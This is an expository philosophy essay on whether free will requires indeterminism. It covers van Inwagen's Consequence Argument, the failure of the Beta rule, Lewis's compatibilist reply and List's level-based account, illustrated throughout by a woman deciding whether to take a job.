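# Free will, indeterminism and the charge of redefinition

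## What do people disagree about when they disagree about free will?

Free will is the control that people have, or believe they have, over their own choices. People rely on the idea when they deliberate, regret a choice, or blame or thank one another. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether such control could exist if earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens later. Some define free will as freedom from causal determination, while others define it by deliberation and control. Opponents of the second definition accuse its defenders of changing the meaning of the term to avoid admitting that free will does not exist. Judging that accusation requires knowing what the parties disagree about, and they disagree about several things at once.

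Maya must decide tonight whether to accept a job in another city. The work is more interesting and better paid than what she does now, but her father and most of her friends live near her current home. She weighs the reasons for a few hours and then writes to accept. Nobody has threatened her, and she is sober and well. People on all sides of the debate can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether she accepted the job of her own free will.

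### Determinism and indeterminism

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. In the classic illustration, the positions and velocities of the Sun, the Earth and the Moon at noon today, together with Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, fix the dates of the coming eclipses, provided that nothing from outside disturbs the three bodies. If determinism is true, the whole world is like this, including Maya's brain. The thesis has to cover the whole world because the state of one part may not fix what happens there later. In Carl Hoefer's example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a woman looks up at night, a bright star catches her eye, and she stays outdoors a little longer. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix that she would stay,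 because the starlight had not yet reached the solar system.

Indeterminism, the denial of determinism, is the view that the past and the laws of nature leave at least some events open. Radioactive decay is the usual example. A radon atom has an even chance of decaying within about four days, and on the standard reading of quantum mechanics nothing about the atom or its surroundings settles when it will decay. One of two exactly similar atoms may decay tonight while the other lasts a month. Decay still follows laws, but they are probabilistic and give only the chances of each outcome. Campbell, Mickelson and White, in *A Companion to Free Will* (2023), quote William James's 1884 description of an indeterministic world as one whose parts have "a certain amount of loose play on one another". Whether the actual world is like that remains controversial, since some interpretations of quantum mechanics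 are deterministic.

Philosophers now generally accept that every event might have a cause even if determinism were false, as Kadri Vihvelin notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003). A dose of radiation, for example, may cause a tumour without making it certain. Even a rare exception makes determinism false. Hoefer imagines a world that is deterministic except that, once in a thousand years, a particle springs into being somewhere in a region with a radius of a thousand light years. Anyone there who worried about free will would have just as much reason to worry as in a fully deterministic world.

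People easily confuse determinism with predictability, coercion and fate. Determinism concerns what the laws and the state of the world entail, whether or not anybody could work it out. Pierre-Simon Laplace encouraged the confusion with predictability in 1820, when he illustrated determinism with an intelligence that knows every force and every position at one instant and so knows the whole future. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start becomes a large one later, so an observer who cannot measure perfectly may fail to predict the system even if the laws fix its every movement. Much in an indeterministic world may also be predictable. Nobody can say when one radon atom will decay, but a physicist can say very accurately what fraction of a trillion will be left after a week. Maya's friends may know perfectly well that she will take the job, but they cannot infer from this whether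 determinism is true.

Coercion is something one person does to another. If the new employer had threatened to hurt Maya's father unless she signed, he would have coerced her, and this would be just as true in a world where atoms decay randomly. Compatibilists, who think that free will and determinism can go together, emphasize the difference between coercion and causation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a version of their argument in which coercion, brainwashing and irresistible urges reduce or remove free will, but "mere causation is nothing like that". An opponent can agree that the laws of nature don't coerce anyone and still hold that determinism removes free will in some other way.

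The most stubborn of the three confusions is between determinism and fatalism, the view that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. Many people picture determinism as the Baron d'Holbach, an eighteenth-century French materialist, did when he compared man to a swimmer carried along by the current whether he consents or not. But if determinism is true, Maya's deliberation is among the causes of her acceptance, and had she not chosen to accept, she would not have written that letter. Vihvelin reports wide agreement on this point among philosophers of both camps. Determinism may imply that her choice had earlier sufficient causes, but it does not follow that her choice had no effect.

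### The positions, and how many philosophers hold them

Compatibilism is the view that there could be free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilism is the view that there could not. Neither view implies that determinism is true or that it is false. A compatibilist may be agnostic about determinism, and may even think, for some unrelated reason, that people lack free will.

Libertarians are incompatibilists who hold that people have free will and therefore that determinism is false. (This view is unrelated to political libertarianism.) Hard determinists are incompatibilists who hold that determinism is true and therefore that nobody has free will. James contrasted them with soft determinists, who accept both determinism and free will. This older scheme classifies people by whether they accept determinism and whether they accept free will, and Campbell and colleagues point out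 that it left no name for those who deny both.

Free-will scepticism holds that nobody has free will, whether or not determinism is true, which makes it a wider view than hard determinism. Derk Pereboom, for example, argues that free will requires sourcehood, the condition that an action originate in the agent and not only in things outside the agent, and that no ordinary human being meets this condition in either case. Galen Strawson goes further and argues that free will is impossible for any being. Strawson counts as an incompatibilist, since he thinks that there would be no free will if determinism were true, but his argument does not depend on determinism. Vihvelin therefore classes views like his separately, as impossibilism.

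Most philosophers are compatibilists. PhilPapers' *Free will* gives the results on this question from the latest large survey of the profession, in 2020. Of 1,758 respondents, 59.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8 per cent libertarianism, and 11.2 per cent the view that there is no free will. Another 4.6 per cent were undecided, 2.5 per cent found the question too unclear to answer, and about 1 per cent thought there was no fact of the matter. Opinion has moved little since the first survey, in 2009. In comparable departments, compatibilism rose from 59.1 to 62.8 per cent and the denial of free will fell from 12.2 to 10.0 per cent.

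These numbers should be read with some care. Fewer than a quarter of the invited philosophers finished the survey, and outside the main English-speaking countries the organisers invited only those who publish in English. The option "no free will" also groups hard determinists with sceptics whose view does not depend on determinism. The question did not define free will, so two respondents who chose different answers may have had different things in mind.

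### Is, requires, has

People often fail to distinguish the claims that free will is indeterminism, that free will requires indeterminism, and that people have free will.

People who define free will as freedom from determination presumably mean something like a person's capacity to make choices that the past and the laws of nature do not settle. Hardly anybody can believe that free will is just indeterminism, since a radon atom decays at a moment that nothing settled in advance, and nobody thinks it has a will. But even the richer definition makes indeterminism part of the meaning of "free will", so compatibilists would be contradicting themselves when they state their theory, not just mistaken.

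The claim that free will requires indeterminism may be the conclusion of an argument rather than part of what "free will" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of water. On a widely held view, water is H2O in every possible case, but the word "water" doesn't mean "H2O", and chemists had to discover that water is H2O. An incompatibilist can similarly say that she and the compatibilist mean the same thing by "free will", and that reflection on the past and the laws shows that nobody could have it in a deterministic world. If she is right, the compatibilist is mistaken about free will but not about what the words mean.

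Incompatibilism does not by itself settle whether people have free will. Hard determinists and libertarians agree that free will requires indeterminism, but disagree about whether anybody has free will. Even a proof of indeterminism would not show that libertarians are right, because indeterminism could be necessary for free will without being sufficient.

Some writers contrast "libertarian free will" with "compatibilist free will", phrases to which the incompatibilist Peter van Inwagen objects. The contrast makes it easy to confuse the claim that free will is by definition freedom from determination with the claim that free will requires indeterminism. The charge of redefinition depends on which claim is meant. If the first is true, a compatibilist who says that a person may have free will in a deterministic world has changed the subject. If only the second is meant, she has denied something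 that her opponent still has to prove.

A compatibilist says that Maya accepted of her own free will, because her own weighing of the reasons produced the acceptance and nothing overrode it. The choice is still hers even if the past settled how she would weigh them. A libertarian also says that she accepted freely, but thinks this is true only if the past and the laws of nature left it open to her to decline, right up to the moment of decision. A hard determinist says that the past and the laws had settled her answer before she was born, so she did not have free will, although her deliberation was real and made a difference. An incompatibilist who has no opinion about determinism must suspend judgement.

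Some sceptics deny that we have free will whether or not determinism is true. They argue that if the past settled Maya's answer, it ultimately came from things she did not control, and if the past left the answer open, whatever tipped the balance was no more under her control. Strawson argues instead that she chose as she did because of the way she is, and she did not make herself that way.

People who disagree about free will disagree partly about the world, and perhaps partly about how much free will requires. Saul Smilansky, himself a qualified sceptic, told Julian Baggini in The Philosophers' Magazine that some philosophers are inclined by temperament to set the bar high, and so deny that there is free will, while others set it lower and think there obviously is. If he is right, two people could agree about every fact of Maya's evening, including what the atoms did, and still disagree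 about whether she had free will.

### Reporting a meaning and laying one down

A person who defines a word may be doing one of several things. She may be indicating how people already use it, which David Hitchcock, in *Definition*, calls reporting. A reporting definition is a hypothesis about usage, so it can be wrong. A stipulative definition announces how the speaker is going to use a word, so it is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an invented example: let a "raimex" be a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Someone may find the word useless, but cannot object that raimexes are really something else. Hitchcock also describes advocating, in which someone uses a definition to take a position on an issue. One way to do this is what C. L. Stevenson called persuasive definition, which gives a word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional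 force. These acts can overlap. Someone who says that two men cannot marry because the word "marriage" does not cover such a couple may be both reporting and advocating.

Philosophers who define "free" are not stipulating a meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a poor fit with existing usage counts as an objection to their definitions. The charge of redefinition depends on this. If a compatibilist merely stipulated that "free will" meant the capacity to weigh reasons and act on the result, her definition could not be false, but it would teach nothing to anyone who had been worrying about Maya. Similarly, a neuroscientist who stipulates that "free will" means choice without causes, and then finds causes, has shown that people lack the thing he stipulated. Whether they lack free will depends on whether his definition also correctly reports how people use the term.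 Rudolf Carnap described a middle case, which he called explication, where the definer respects the central uses of a word and stipulates the rest.

### The search for a neutral starting point

Ideally, the debate would begin from a definition that captures something all the parties already mean by "free will" and leaves their dispute open. One candidate is the ability to do otherwise, meaning the ability, at the time of a choice, to choose something other than what one does choose. On this definition, Maya has free will tonight if she is able to accept and also able to decline. According to Campbell and colleagues, the leading philosophers in both camps from about 1965 to 1985 assumed that free will was some ability of this kind and argued over which one.

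The definition is neutral only until "able" is given a precise meaning. Suppose it means that Maya could have declined with everything up to the moment of choice exactly as it was. Then the incompatibilist is right, because if determinism is true, every possible world with the same past and the same laws has the same future, and so Maya accepts in all of them. Suppose instead it means that she would have declined if she had chosen to. Then determinism is compatible with her being able to decline, because it doesn't imply that she would have accepted even after choosing not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) records long-standing objections that the first reading is arguably too strict and the second too lax.

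Another complaint is that the definition excludes anyone who thinks free will consists in being the source of one's actions (sourcehood). This complaint gained force after 1969, when Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who acts for his own reasons while a bystander stands ready to make him do the same thing if he wavers. The bystander never intervenes. Many readers concluded that the man is responsible for what he does even though he could not have done otherwise.

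Partly for that reason, many philosophers now start from moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some define free will as the strongest kind of control that responsibility requires, "whatever that turns out to be". They usually mean responsibility in the sense Pereboom calls basic desert, in which an agent deserves blame or praise just because she did what she did, knowing its moral status, regardless of any good that blaming or praising her would do. The definition leaves open whether the control consists in having alternatives, being the source of one's actions, or being responsive to reasons.

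Defining free will as the control needed for moral responsibility may only shift the disagreement to what responsibility is. Thomas Hobbes thought that blame and punishment are justified because they deter and reform, and a modest kind of control seems to be enough for that purpose. Someone who insists on basic desert will probably ask for more. So the definition can favour either side, depending on one's view of responsibility. It also fits Maya's case slightly awkwardly, since nobody is going to praise or blame her for changing jobs. To apply it, one has to add something like a promise to her father that she would stay, ask whether she had enough control to deserve his reproach, and then make the reasonable but unproven assumption that she has the same control in the version without the promise.

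Vihvelin objects more strongly. She writes that "a change in definitions has crept into the literature", so that many philosophers now use "compatibilism" for a thesis about determinism and moral responsibility. If free will is by definition the control that responsibility requires, it is a contradiction to say that people lack free will but are still morally responsible, yet this view does not look contradictory. Vihvelin is herself a compatibilist, but she attributes the change mostly to other compatibilists, who were influenced by Frankfurt and replaced the old question with the one about responsibility. Other philosophers had adopted this definition of free will in order to be neutral.

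## Why do many philosophers hold that free will requires indeterminism?

Incompatibilism would need no proof if "free will" simply meant freedom from determination. But Peter van Inwagen's *Thinking about Free Will* describes how hard it was to publish one. In 1965, as a first-year graduate student, he made a remark that took incompatibilism for granted. Another student, Myles Brand, told him that most philosophers believed the opposite and explained their arguments. Van Inwagen thought of a counterargument almost immediately, but many journals rejected it before it was published in 1975. He says the referees thought everybody knew its conclusion was false. So they can't have used "free will" to mean something that determinism excludes by definition.

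The argument changed many minds. Van Inwagen reports that Ted Warfield, who knew the field unusually well, guessed some years after 1990 that most analytic philosophers who had worked on free will were incompatibilists, although most analytic philosophers were not. This was only Warfield's impression, but it suggests that the large compatibilist majority in the surveys may not reflect opinion among specialists.

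In *Metaphysics*, van Inwagen (2009) compares a person making a decision to a traveller at a fork in the road. On his account, to have free will is to be able, at least sometimes, to take more than one of the forks. A compatibilist can accept this definition of free will as the ability to do otherwise and still hold that Maya had that ability even if the past had settled which fork she would take.

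The picture of the road suggests a quick argument against the compatibilist. A traveller can take only those roads that continue the one she is on. If determinism is true, only one future continues the actual past in accordance with the actual laws, so the road has no forks. Kadri Vihvelin objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that without the metaphor, the premise is just that people are able to do only what is consistent with the whole actual past and the actual laws. Compatibilists deny this, so an incompatibilist who wants to persuade them has to start from something they already believe.

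### The Consequence Argument

Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument starts from two premises that hardly anybody disputes: what happened before we were born is not up to us, and neither are the laws of nature. If determinism is true, everything we do is a consequence of the two together. He concludes that, in that case, what we do is not up to us either.

He also puts the argument in terms of possible futures. Suppose that Maya lives in a deterministic world and is going to accept the job, but is able to decline. A future in which she declines would either break from its own past, continue a past that differs from the actual one all the way back to the Big Bang, or obey different laws. Van Inwagen, whose own example is a prisoner who is supposedly able to escape, thinks it obvious that nobody can bring about any such future.

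The version that philosophers discuss most is a formal proof from his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*. It uses an operator, N. "Np" means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. For example, N applies to "the Earth has a moon", but presumably not to "Maya lives in a flat", since she could have rented a house. The symbol □ means "it is logically necessary that", and the arrow means "if … then". There are two rules of inference:

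- Alpha: from □p, infer Np. Nobody has a choice about a logical necessity.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Van Inwagen illustrates Beta with an exploding sun. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes in the year 2000, and nobody has a choice about whether, if it explodes then, all life on Earth ends that year, then nobody has a choice about whether all life on Earth ends that year.

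Let H be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were any people, L the conjunction of all the laws of nature, and P the sentence "Maya accepts the job". The proof assumes determinism and has seven steps:

1. □((H & L) → P). This is what determinism implies about Maya: the remote past and the laws together entail that she accepts.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This rearranges step 1 by ordinary logic.
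3. N(H → (L → P)). This follows from step 2 by Alpha.
4. NH. This is a premise: nobody has ever had a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → P). This follows from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. This is a premise: nobody has ever had a choice about the laws.
7. NP. This follows from steps 5 and 6 by Beta: nobody, Maya included, has ever had a choice about whether she accepts.

Any other true sentence could replace P, so if the proof works and determinism is true, nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

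Van Inwagen's point is only that nobody had any choice about the remote past or the laws. Both could have been different, and then Maya might have declined, so he does not conclude that her acceptance was necessary. The fatalist makes that mistake. It is necessary that if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow, but it doesn't follow that tomorrow's rain is necessary. Van Inwagen's premises do not mention free will, and a compatibilist seems to have as much reason as anyone to accept them.

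### The coin nobody tossed

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid. They noticed that Alpha and Beta together imply agglomeration, which says that if nobody has a choice about p (Np), and nobody has a choice about q (Nq), then nobody has a choice about whether p and q are both true. Hausmann (2025) sets out the derivation in *How to Make Beta Better*. It is a logical truth that if p, then if q, then p and q, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about that. Applying Beta with Np gives N(q → (p & q)), and applying it again with Nq gives N(p & q).

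But agglomeration is false. Suppose Maya has a fair coin and doesn't toss it. The coin does not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, nobody had a choice about its not landing tails. But Maya did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, since she could have tossed it. Alpha looks almost impossible to deny, so Beta must be invalid, as van Inwagen conceded in 2000.

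The coin has little to do with determinism, and most incompatibilists concluded that the proof needed repair. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield kept the operator and weakened the rule, so that one may infer Nq from Np only if p logically entails q. The proof then becomes very short. Nobody has a choice about whether H and L are both true, and together they entail P, so nobody has a choice about P. But N(H & L) must now be a premise, because without agglomeration an incompatibilist can't derive it from NH and NL. It is plausible, though a committed compatibilist could reply that Maya's declining would be like tossing the coin, in that she has no choice about the past and none about the laws but does have a choice about whether both are as they are.

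Van Inwagen changed the operator instead. He now calls a truth untouchable if nobody is, or ever has been, able to do something such that, if she did it, that truth might have been false. The coin is then no longer a counterexample. Maya was able to toss it, and if she had, it might have landed heads, so it is not an untouchable truth that the coin didn't land heads.

Hausmann argues that the new version of Beta is valid, given standard principles about counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened if something had been different). A truth is untouchable if it would still have been true whatever anyone had done, among the things they were able to do. If p would still have been true whatever anyone did, and p entails q, then q would still have been true too. Van Inwagen is less sure, perhaps because he was once almost certain of the old Beta. If Hausmann is right, anyone who rejects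 the conclusion has to deny that the past and the laws are untouchable.

The new operator is more technical than it looks. Suppose that being "able to falsify" a proposition means being able to do something such that, if one did it, the proposition might be false. Then, as Hausmann points out, a barber who can and does shave himself is able to falsify the proposition that 2 + 2 = 5, because he shaves himself and the proposition is false. This doesn't directly undermine the argument, since H and L are true, but it is a reason for caution. People are certain that they can't do anything about the past, but it isn't obvious that they are equally certain that the past is untouchable in van Inwagen's sense.

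### If she had chosen to

Long before van Inwagen, compatibilists had an account of ability that seemed to remove the problem. On this account, which goes back to David Hume and is called the conditional analysis, Maya was able to decline if she would have declined had she chosen to.

If the analysis is correct, the original proof fails because Beta is invalid. The premises are true because nobody would succeed in changing the remote past or the laws by trying, but the conclusion is false because Maya would have succeeded in declining if she had tried. The compatibilist needs a different reply to the repaired proof, which is that Maya was able to decline, and that if she had, H or L would have been false, so the conjunction of H and L was not untouchable.

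The analysis seems to be wrong about ability, because the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological horror of blood who is offered a bowl of small red sweets that remind him of it. He would eat one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose to, so he seems unable to eat one. It doesn't help to add that he must also be able to choose, because the compatibilist would then have to analyse that ability too, and "he would have chosen to if he had chosen to choose to" doesn't explain it. J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a very short putt. He tried to hole it, so it isn't true that he would have holed it if he had tried, but he may well have been able to.

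Most compatibilists gave up the simple analysis. Vihvelin thinks they gave up too early, because the debate took place before philosophers had a good theory of counterfactuals. She and some others have since argued that abilities are, or are like, dispositions. A glass wrapped in thick padding would not break if someone dropped it, but it is still fragile. Similarly, a golfer may have an ability even if she fails on one occasion. Critics object that these newer accounts also depart from what people ordinarily mean by "can".

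Incompatibilists used to reply that Beta was more plausible than any compatibilist account of ability. That reply is weaker now that Beta has turned out to be invalid, though the repaired rule may deserve the confidence they placed in Beta. Either way, a compatibilist can answer van Inwagen without saying what ability is.

### Breaking a law

David Lewis gave such an answer in 1981, in a paper called "Are We Free to Break the Laws?". He pretends that determinism is true, that he did not raise his hand to vote at a department meeting, and that he was able to raise it. If he had raised it, either the past or the laws would have been different. Van Inwagen seems to have shown that Lewis is claiming an incredible power. But there are two claims here that are easy to confuse. Applied to Maya, they are:

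- She was able to do something such that, if she had done it, a law would have been broken.
- She was able to do something such that, if she had done it, her act would itself have broken a law or caused a law to be broken.

Only the second claim is incredible. It is like saying that someone can throw a stone faster than light. Lewis says that a compatibilist is committed only to the first claim.

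Lewis's theory of counterfactuals explains how the first could be true without the second. On this theory, if Maya had declined, history would have been exactly as it actually was until shortly before her decision, when a small event contrary to the actual laws would have happened. For example, a few neurons might have fired that in fact stayed quiet. Lewis calls such an event a miracle, though it would break only our laws, not those of the imagined world. The miracle would have caused her to decline, but her declining would neither have caused the miracle nor been one.

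Other compatibilists keep the laws as they are and say that if Maya had declined, the past would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang. She would not have caused that difference either. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, call the two camps local miracle compatibilists and multiple pasts compatibilists. They think both views have a drawback, because we think that what we can do now depends on the past and the actual laws.

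Van Inwagen replies that Lewis has in effect given ordinary people the ability to perform miracles. A reviewer of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sides with Lewis. Ordinarily, being able to break a window means being able to do something that would cause it to break. We know for certain that we cannot cause the past or the laws of nature to be different, or make them different by what we do. But according to the reviewer, we have no firm intuitions about whether we can do things that we would do only if they were different.

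The reviewer's example is a woman who has a button in front of her and no desire to press it. She doesn't press it, but she says afterwards that she was able to, and that if she had pressed it, she would have wanted to press it just before. So she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, the recent past would have been slightly different. This conclusion seems harmless, and the example does not assume determinism.

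Van Inwagen would deny that she was able to press the button. He holds that someone who sees every reason to do one thing and none to do another is unable to do the other. He concludes that people seldom make free choices, and that someone who answers the telephone without thinking was not able to let it ring. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, thanked him for "the lovely reductio of incompatibilism". (Maya, who had serious reasons on both sides, might be one of the exceptions.) I find it easier to believe that people can do things that would have required a slightly different past than that they can hardly ever do otherwise. But the example only supports an ability to do something that would have required a desire the person lacked a moment earlier. An incompatibilist could accept this and still deny that Maya was able to do something that would have required a different law.

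The reviewer calls Lewis's reply decisive. Vihvelin, though a compatibilist, is more cautious. She agrees that Lewis has shown that compatibilists needn't claim any incredible power, but grants that even the lesser ability is hard to believe in. It is natural to think that we can do only what would not require the past or the laws to be different. Incompatibilism follows almost immediately from this, but it is the same premise as the one about the road, which compatibilists need not accept.

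Whether the argument succeeds depends on what "having no choice about" something means. If it means being unable to cause or constitute a difference, the premises about the past and the laws are obvious, but Lewis can accept them and reject the conclusion, because Maya could have made it false that she accepted by declining. If it means what van Inwagen now means by "untouchable", the reasoning seems to be valid, but Lewis can reject one of the premises. Hausmann, who defends the validity of the repaired argument, suspects that nobody has yet found a version that is valid, intuitively plausible and natural in its use of the key notions. This doesn't refute incompatibilism, since an incompatibilist may find it evident that the past and the laws are untouchable. But that claim is more controversial than the claim that nobody chose what happened before they were born.

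### Choices and atoms

Christian List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, thinks both sides have looked for alternatives in the wrong place. He objects that the conditional analysis waters down the notion of free will. He agrees with libertarians that a free agent must have more than one real possibility open to her, but denies that determinism in physics would rule this out.

His argument depends on our being able to describe the same system in more or less detail. Many different arrangements of molecules give a cup of tea the same temperature, and many different arrangements of atoms in Maya's brain could presumably give her the same beliefs, desires and worries at nine o'clock this evening. If each arrangement can develop in only one way, with some leading her to accept and others to decline, then physics is deterministic, but Maya's state of mind at nine o'clock is consistent with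 either choice. List draws a small model of this, with six moments of time, in which the histories of the detailed states never branch but those of the coarser states do.

Nobody seems to dispute the model, but List still has to explain why the coarser description should settle what Maya can do. He argues that we should accept as real whatever is indispensable to our best theories, and that our best theories of human behaviour, in psychology and economics, describe people as choosing among options. Unemployment does not appear in quantum mechanics, yet nobody concludes that it is an illusion. He adds that the Consequence Argument wrongly combines terms from different levels of description, "the laws of physics" and "having a choice".

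List concedes to the incompatibilists that free will requires indeterminism, but he thinks it requires it in psychology and not in physics. If psychology turned out to be deterministic, he says, people would not have free will of the kind he defends.

Cyr and Gilley reply that we know more about Maya than her state of mind. A different physical state would have given her the same thoughts and led her to decline, but she was not in that state. They compare her case to a video game in which either of two strings of code could produce the same scene on the screen. To the player, the game seems able to go either way. But if the program is deterministic and the first string is running, only one outcome is possible, and a player who learned this would be right to conclude that the other was never available. Cyr and Gilley also see nothing incoherent in mixing vocabularies, as in saying that nobody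 has a choice about whether there is an electron in a particle collider. That claim might even be false, if someone put the electron there by pressing a button.

List rejects the complaint that his alternatives reflect only our ignorance. He says indeterminism in psychology just means that one psychological state can lead to more than one other, and that objecting that the atoms determine which one follows only repeats that physics is deterministic. This is a fair defence of his definition, but it does not help Maya much if she wants to know whether she can decline with the brain she actually has.

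*Compatibilist Libertarianism* (Wright 2022) makes roughly this complaint, arguing that List does not address the traditional problem. Economists may need to assume that people have options in order to explain what they do, but explaining behaviour is different from justifying it. An anthropologist might explain an ancient religion very well without showing that anybody had reason to practise it. Similarly, a theory that explains why we blame one another may not settle whether anyone deserves blame. If blame is justified only when a person could have done otherwise in some stronger sense, List has not shown that anyone could have done otherwise in that sense.

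Wright also argues that List's "can" is not the ordinary one. Suppose you live in London and wonder on Friday night whether to visit a friend in Manchester on Saturday, but you stay in London. If determinism is true, the atoms of your body could not have been anywhere else that day. You can't go to Manchester without your body, and your body can't go without its atoms, so it seems that you could not have gone.

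List would probably object to the step from what the atoms could do to what the body could do, because it moves from one level to another. Wright defends this step by describing a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if the atom goes through and a green one if it doesn't. Sometimes the light is red and sometimes green, so on List's view either light can come on at any firing. But suppose a detector has measured the atom and we know it will go through. Hardly anyone would still say that the green light could come on this time. I find this convincing about the machine. It settles the question about people only if we use "can" in the same way for people as for machines, which a compatibilist may well doubt.

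Wright notes that List calls his own proposal a very mild revision of our technical vocabulary. If it is a revision, List's free will is not quite what people were worried about, and he still has to show that it is enough for responsibility.

Cyr and Gilley discuss two other recent attempts to avoid having to deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws are. Scott Sehon argues that we explain actions by their purposes, not their causes. Maya accepts the job to do more interesting work, and this purpose explains her acceptance without mentioning the distant past. Determinism is about causes, so Sehon thinks it does not threaten freedom. Cyr and Gilley answer that even if the distant past does not explain why Maya accepted, the past and the laws still entail that she did, and the Consequence Argument requires only this entailment.

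They also use a case from Alfred Mele in which Martians take over Norm's body and use rays to carry out whatever he intends, letting go as soon as he changes his mind. Norm never notices. Cyr and Gilley think it clear that he is not free to do otherwise, although he would have done otherwise if he had intended to. If they are right, the case also counts against the conditional analysis. I am not sure they are, because the Martians do exactly what Norm wants, and he may seem to have lost only the usual connection between his brain and his limbs.

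Ned Markosian holds that an action is free if the agent herself causes it, and that she can do so even when earlier events also cause it. If she is one of the causes of what she does next, he says, then it is partly up to her, even though she had no say over the distant past or what followed from it. Cyr and Gilley reply that adding the agent as a cause does not give her another option. If the past and the laws are fixed, Maya will accept whether or not she is among the causes. Markosian denies that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise. That may be a good view, but it means he doesn't need to answer the Consequence Argument, which is about that ability.

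Cyr and Gilley conclude that anyone who holds that people can have alternatives in a deterministic world must say whether she rejects the fixity of the past or the fixity of the laws, and why. Lewis at least does this openly. Cyr and Gilley allow that facts about psychology, purposes or agents might one day provide a reason for rejecting one or the other, but they think List, Sehon and Markosian have not yet given such a reason.

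### Could have, might have, was able to

Dennett once took incompatibilists to be assuming that a responsible person could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. That would make their argument pointless, since in a deterministic world exactly the same circumstances always have the same outcome. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, attributes this reading to the two meanings of "could have". "You could have ended my career" means "you might have" when it is a complaint about a careless remark, and "you were able to" when it thanks someone who had the chance to take revenge and didn't. Van Inwagen says that incompatibilists began with the claim that a responsible person was able to do otherwise, and then tried to prove that she might have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances.

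Defining free will as the power to choose otherwise given exactly the same past and laws therefore puts van Inwagen's conclusion into the definition. Someone who does this no longer needs his argument, but has no argument against a compatibilist who uses the words differently. If van Inwagen's argument is sound, it shows that the ability to do otherwise requires indeterminism, but not that indeterminism is part of what the words mean.

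Van Inwagen goes further and says that there is no concept of free will for a definition to get right or wrong. He says that when he was a student, "free will" was a technical term, and defining it by the ability to do otherwise was only an abbreviation. He could rewrite his 1983 book without the word "free". The question would be whether someone deciding between two courses of action could be able to take each of them if determinism is true.

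So van Inwagen's argument does not show that compatibilists who define free will by deliberation and control have misused the term. But to answer his question, they must still say whether Maya was able to decline. They can say that she was, and defend this as Lewis does, or say that it doesn't matter whether she was, perhaps because they accept Harry Frankfurt's argument that responsibility does not require alternatives.

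The argument does depend on the meaning of "able". Van Inwagen insists that he and Lewis both use the word as ordinary speakers do when they are deciding what to do, and that one of them must therefore be mistaken. *How (Not) To Think About the Sense of 'Able'* (Kittle, 2021) argues that van Inwagen's recent attempt to specify the relevant sense is flawed. Even if van Inwagen is right about everything, he has shown only that Maya could not have had a choice in a deterministic world. She might have no more control over an undetermined choice than over the decay of a radon atom.

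## Would indeterminism by itself give anyone free will?

The radon atom example shows that free will is not simply the absence of causal determination. Requiring the undetermined event to happen in a person does not solve the problem. Suppose a molecule in one of Maya's nerves happens to move one way when it could as easily have moved another. The nerve fires, and her arm jerks and knocks a glass to the floor. Neither the past nor the laws of nature settled that her arm would move, yet nobody would say that she moved it freely, or even that she moved it.

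Even an undetermined decision need not be free. Balaguer (2023), in *Libertarianism*, imagines Martians controlling all of a person's decisions by remote control, with some indeterministic gaps between their signals and the decisions. The decisions are undetermined, but the person still has no free will in any sense of the term.

Many kinds of indeterminism have nothing to do with freedom. Mackie (2018), in *Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Chance*, mentions undetermined events at the bottom of the ocean and the possibility that one's parents met by pure chance. Her most instructive example is her friend Alan, who decides at ten o'clock on Tuesday to buy a book. While he is deliberating, it is undetermined whether he will drop dead before he finishes. His decision is therefore undetermined, because it might never happen. But libertarians want it to be open whether Alan will decide to buy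 the book or do something else instead, and dying doesn't count as doing something.

Almost no libertarian believes that this openness is enough either. Robert Nozick, who tried to work out a libertarian theory in 1981, wrote that if our actions were random, like uranium 238's emission of an alpha particle, we would have no basis for responsibility. Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic (2016), in *Free will is compatible with randomness*, quote him and come about as close to the bare definition as anyone. They begin with the ability to make a decision that prior events do not completely determine, but their exact definition requires that the agent have at least two possible options and full control over which one she chooses. They point out that an agent can intentionally toss a coin but cannot intentionally get heads, so she cannot freely choose to get heads.

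The phrase "causal indeterminism" can cause confusion because philosophers also use it as a name for a libertarian theory, event-causal libertarianism. On that theory, an agent's reasons cause her free choices without making them certain. The theory's defenders do not think that every undetermined event is free.

### A thousand evenings

Van Inwagen believes that people have free will and that it requires indeterminism, but he also gave the best-known argument that indeterminism makes free will impossible. Suppose that Maya's decision is undetermined. She accepts the job, and then God returns the world to exactly how it was a minute before she decided and lets it run again, a thousand times. Since nothing settles what she will do, she accepts in some of the replays, say about 700, and declines in the rest.

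In an example of van Inwagen's, reproduced in the critical article *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, Alice is deciding whether to lie. Her decision is replayed many times from the same starting point, and she tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. As the number of replays grows, the proportions settle down, and anyone watching will become convinced that the outcome of the next replay is a matter of chance. But the original decision does not differ from the replays in any relevant way. If it is a matter of chance whether Alice lies in the next replay, it was also a matter of chance what she did the first time.

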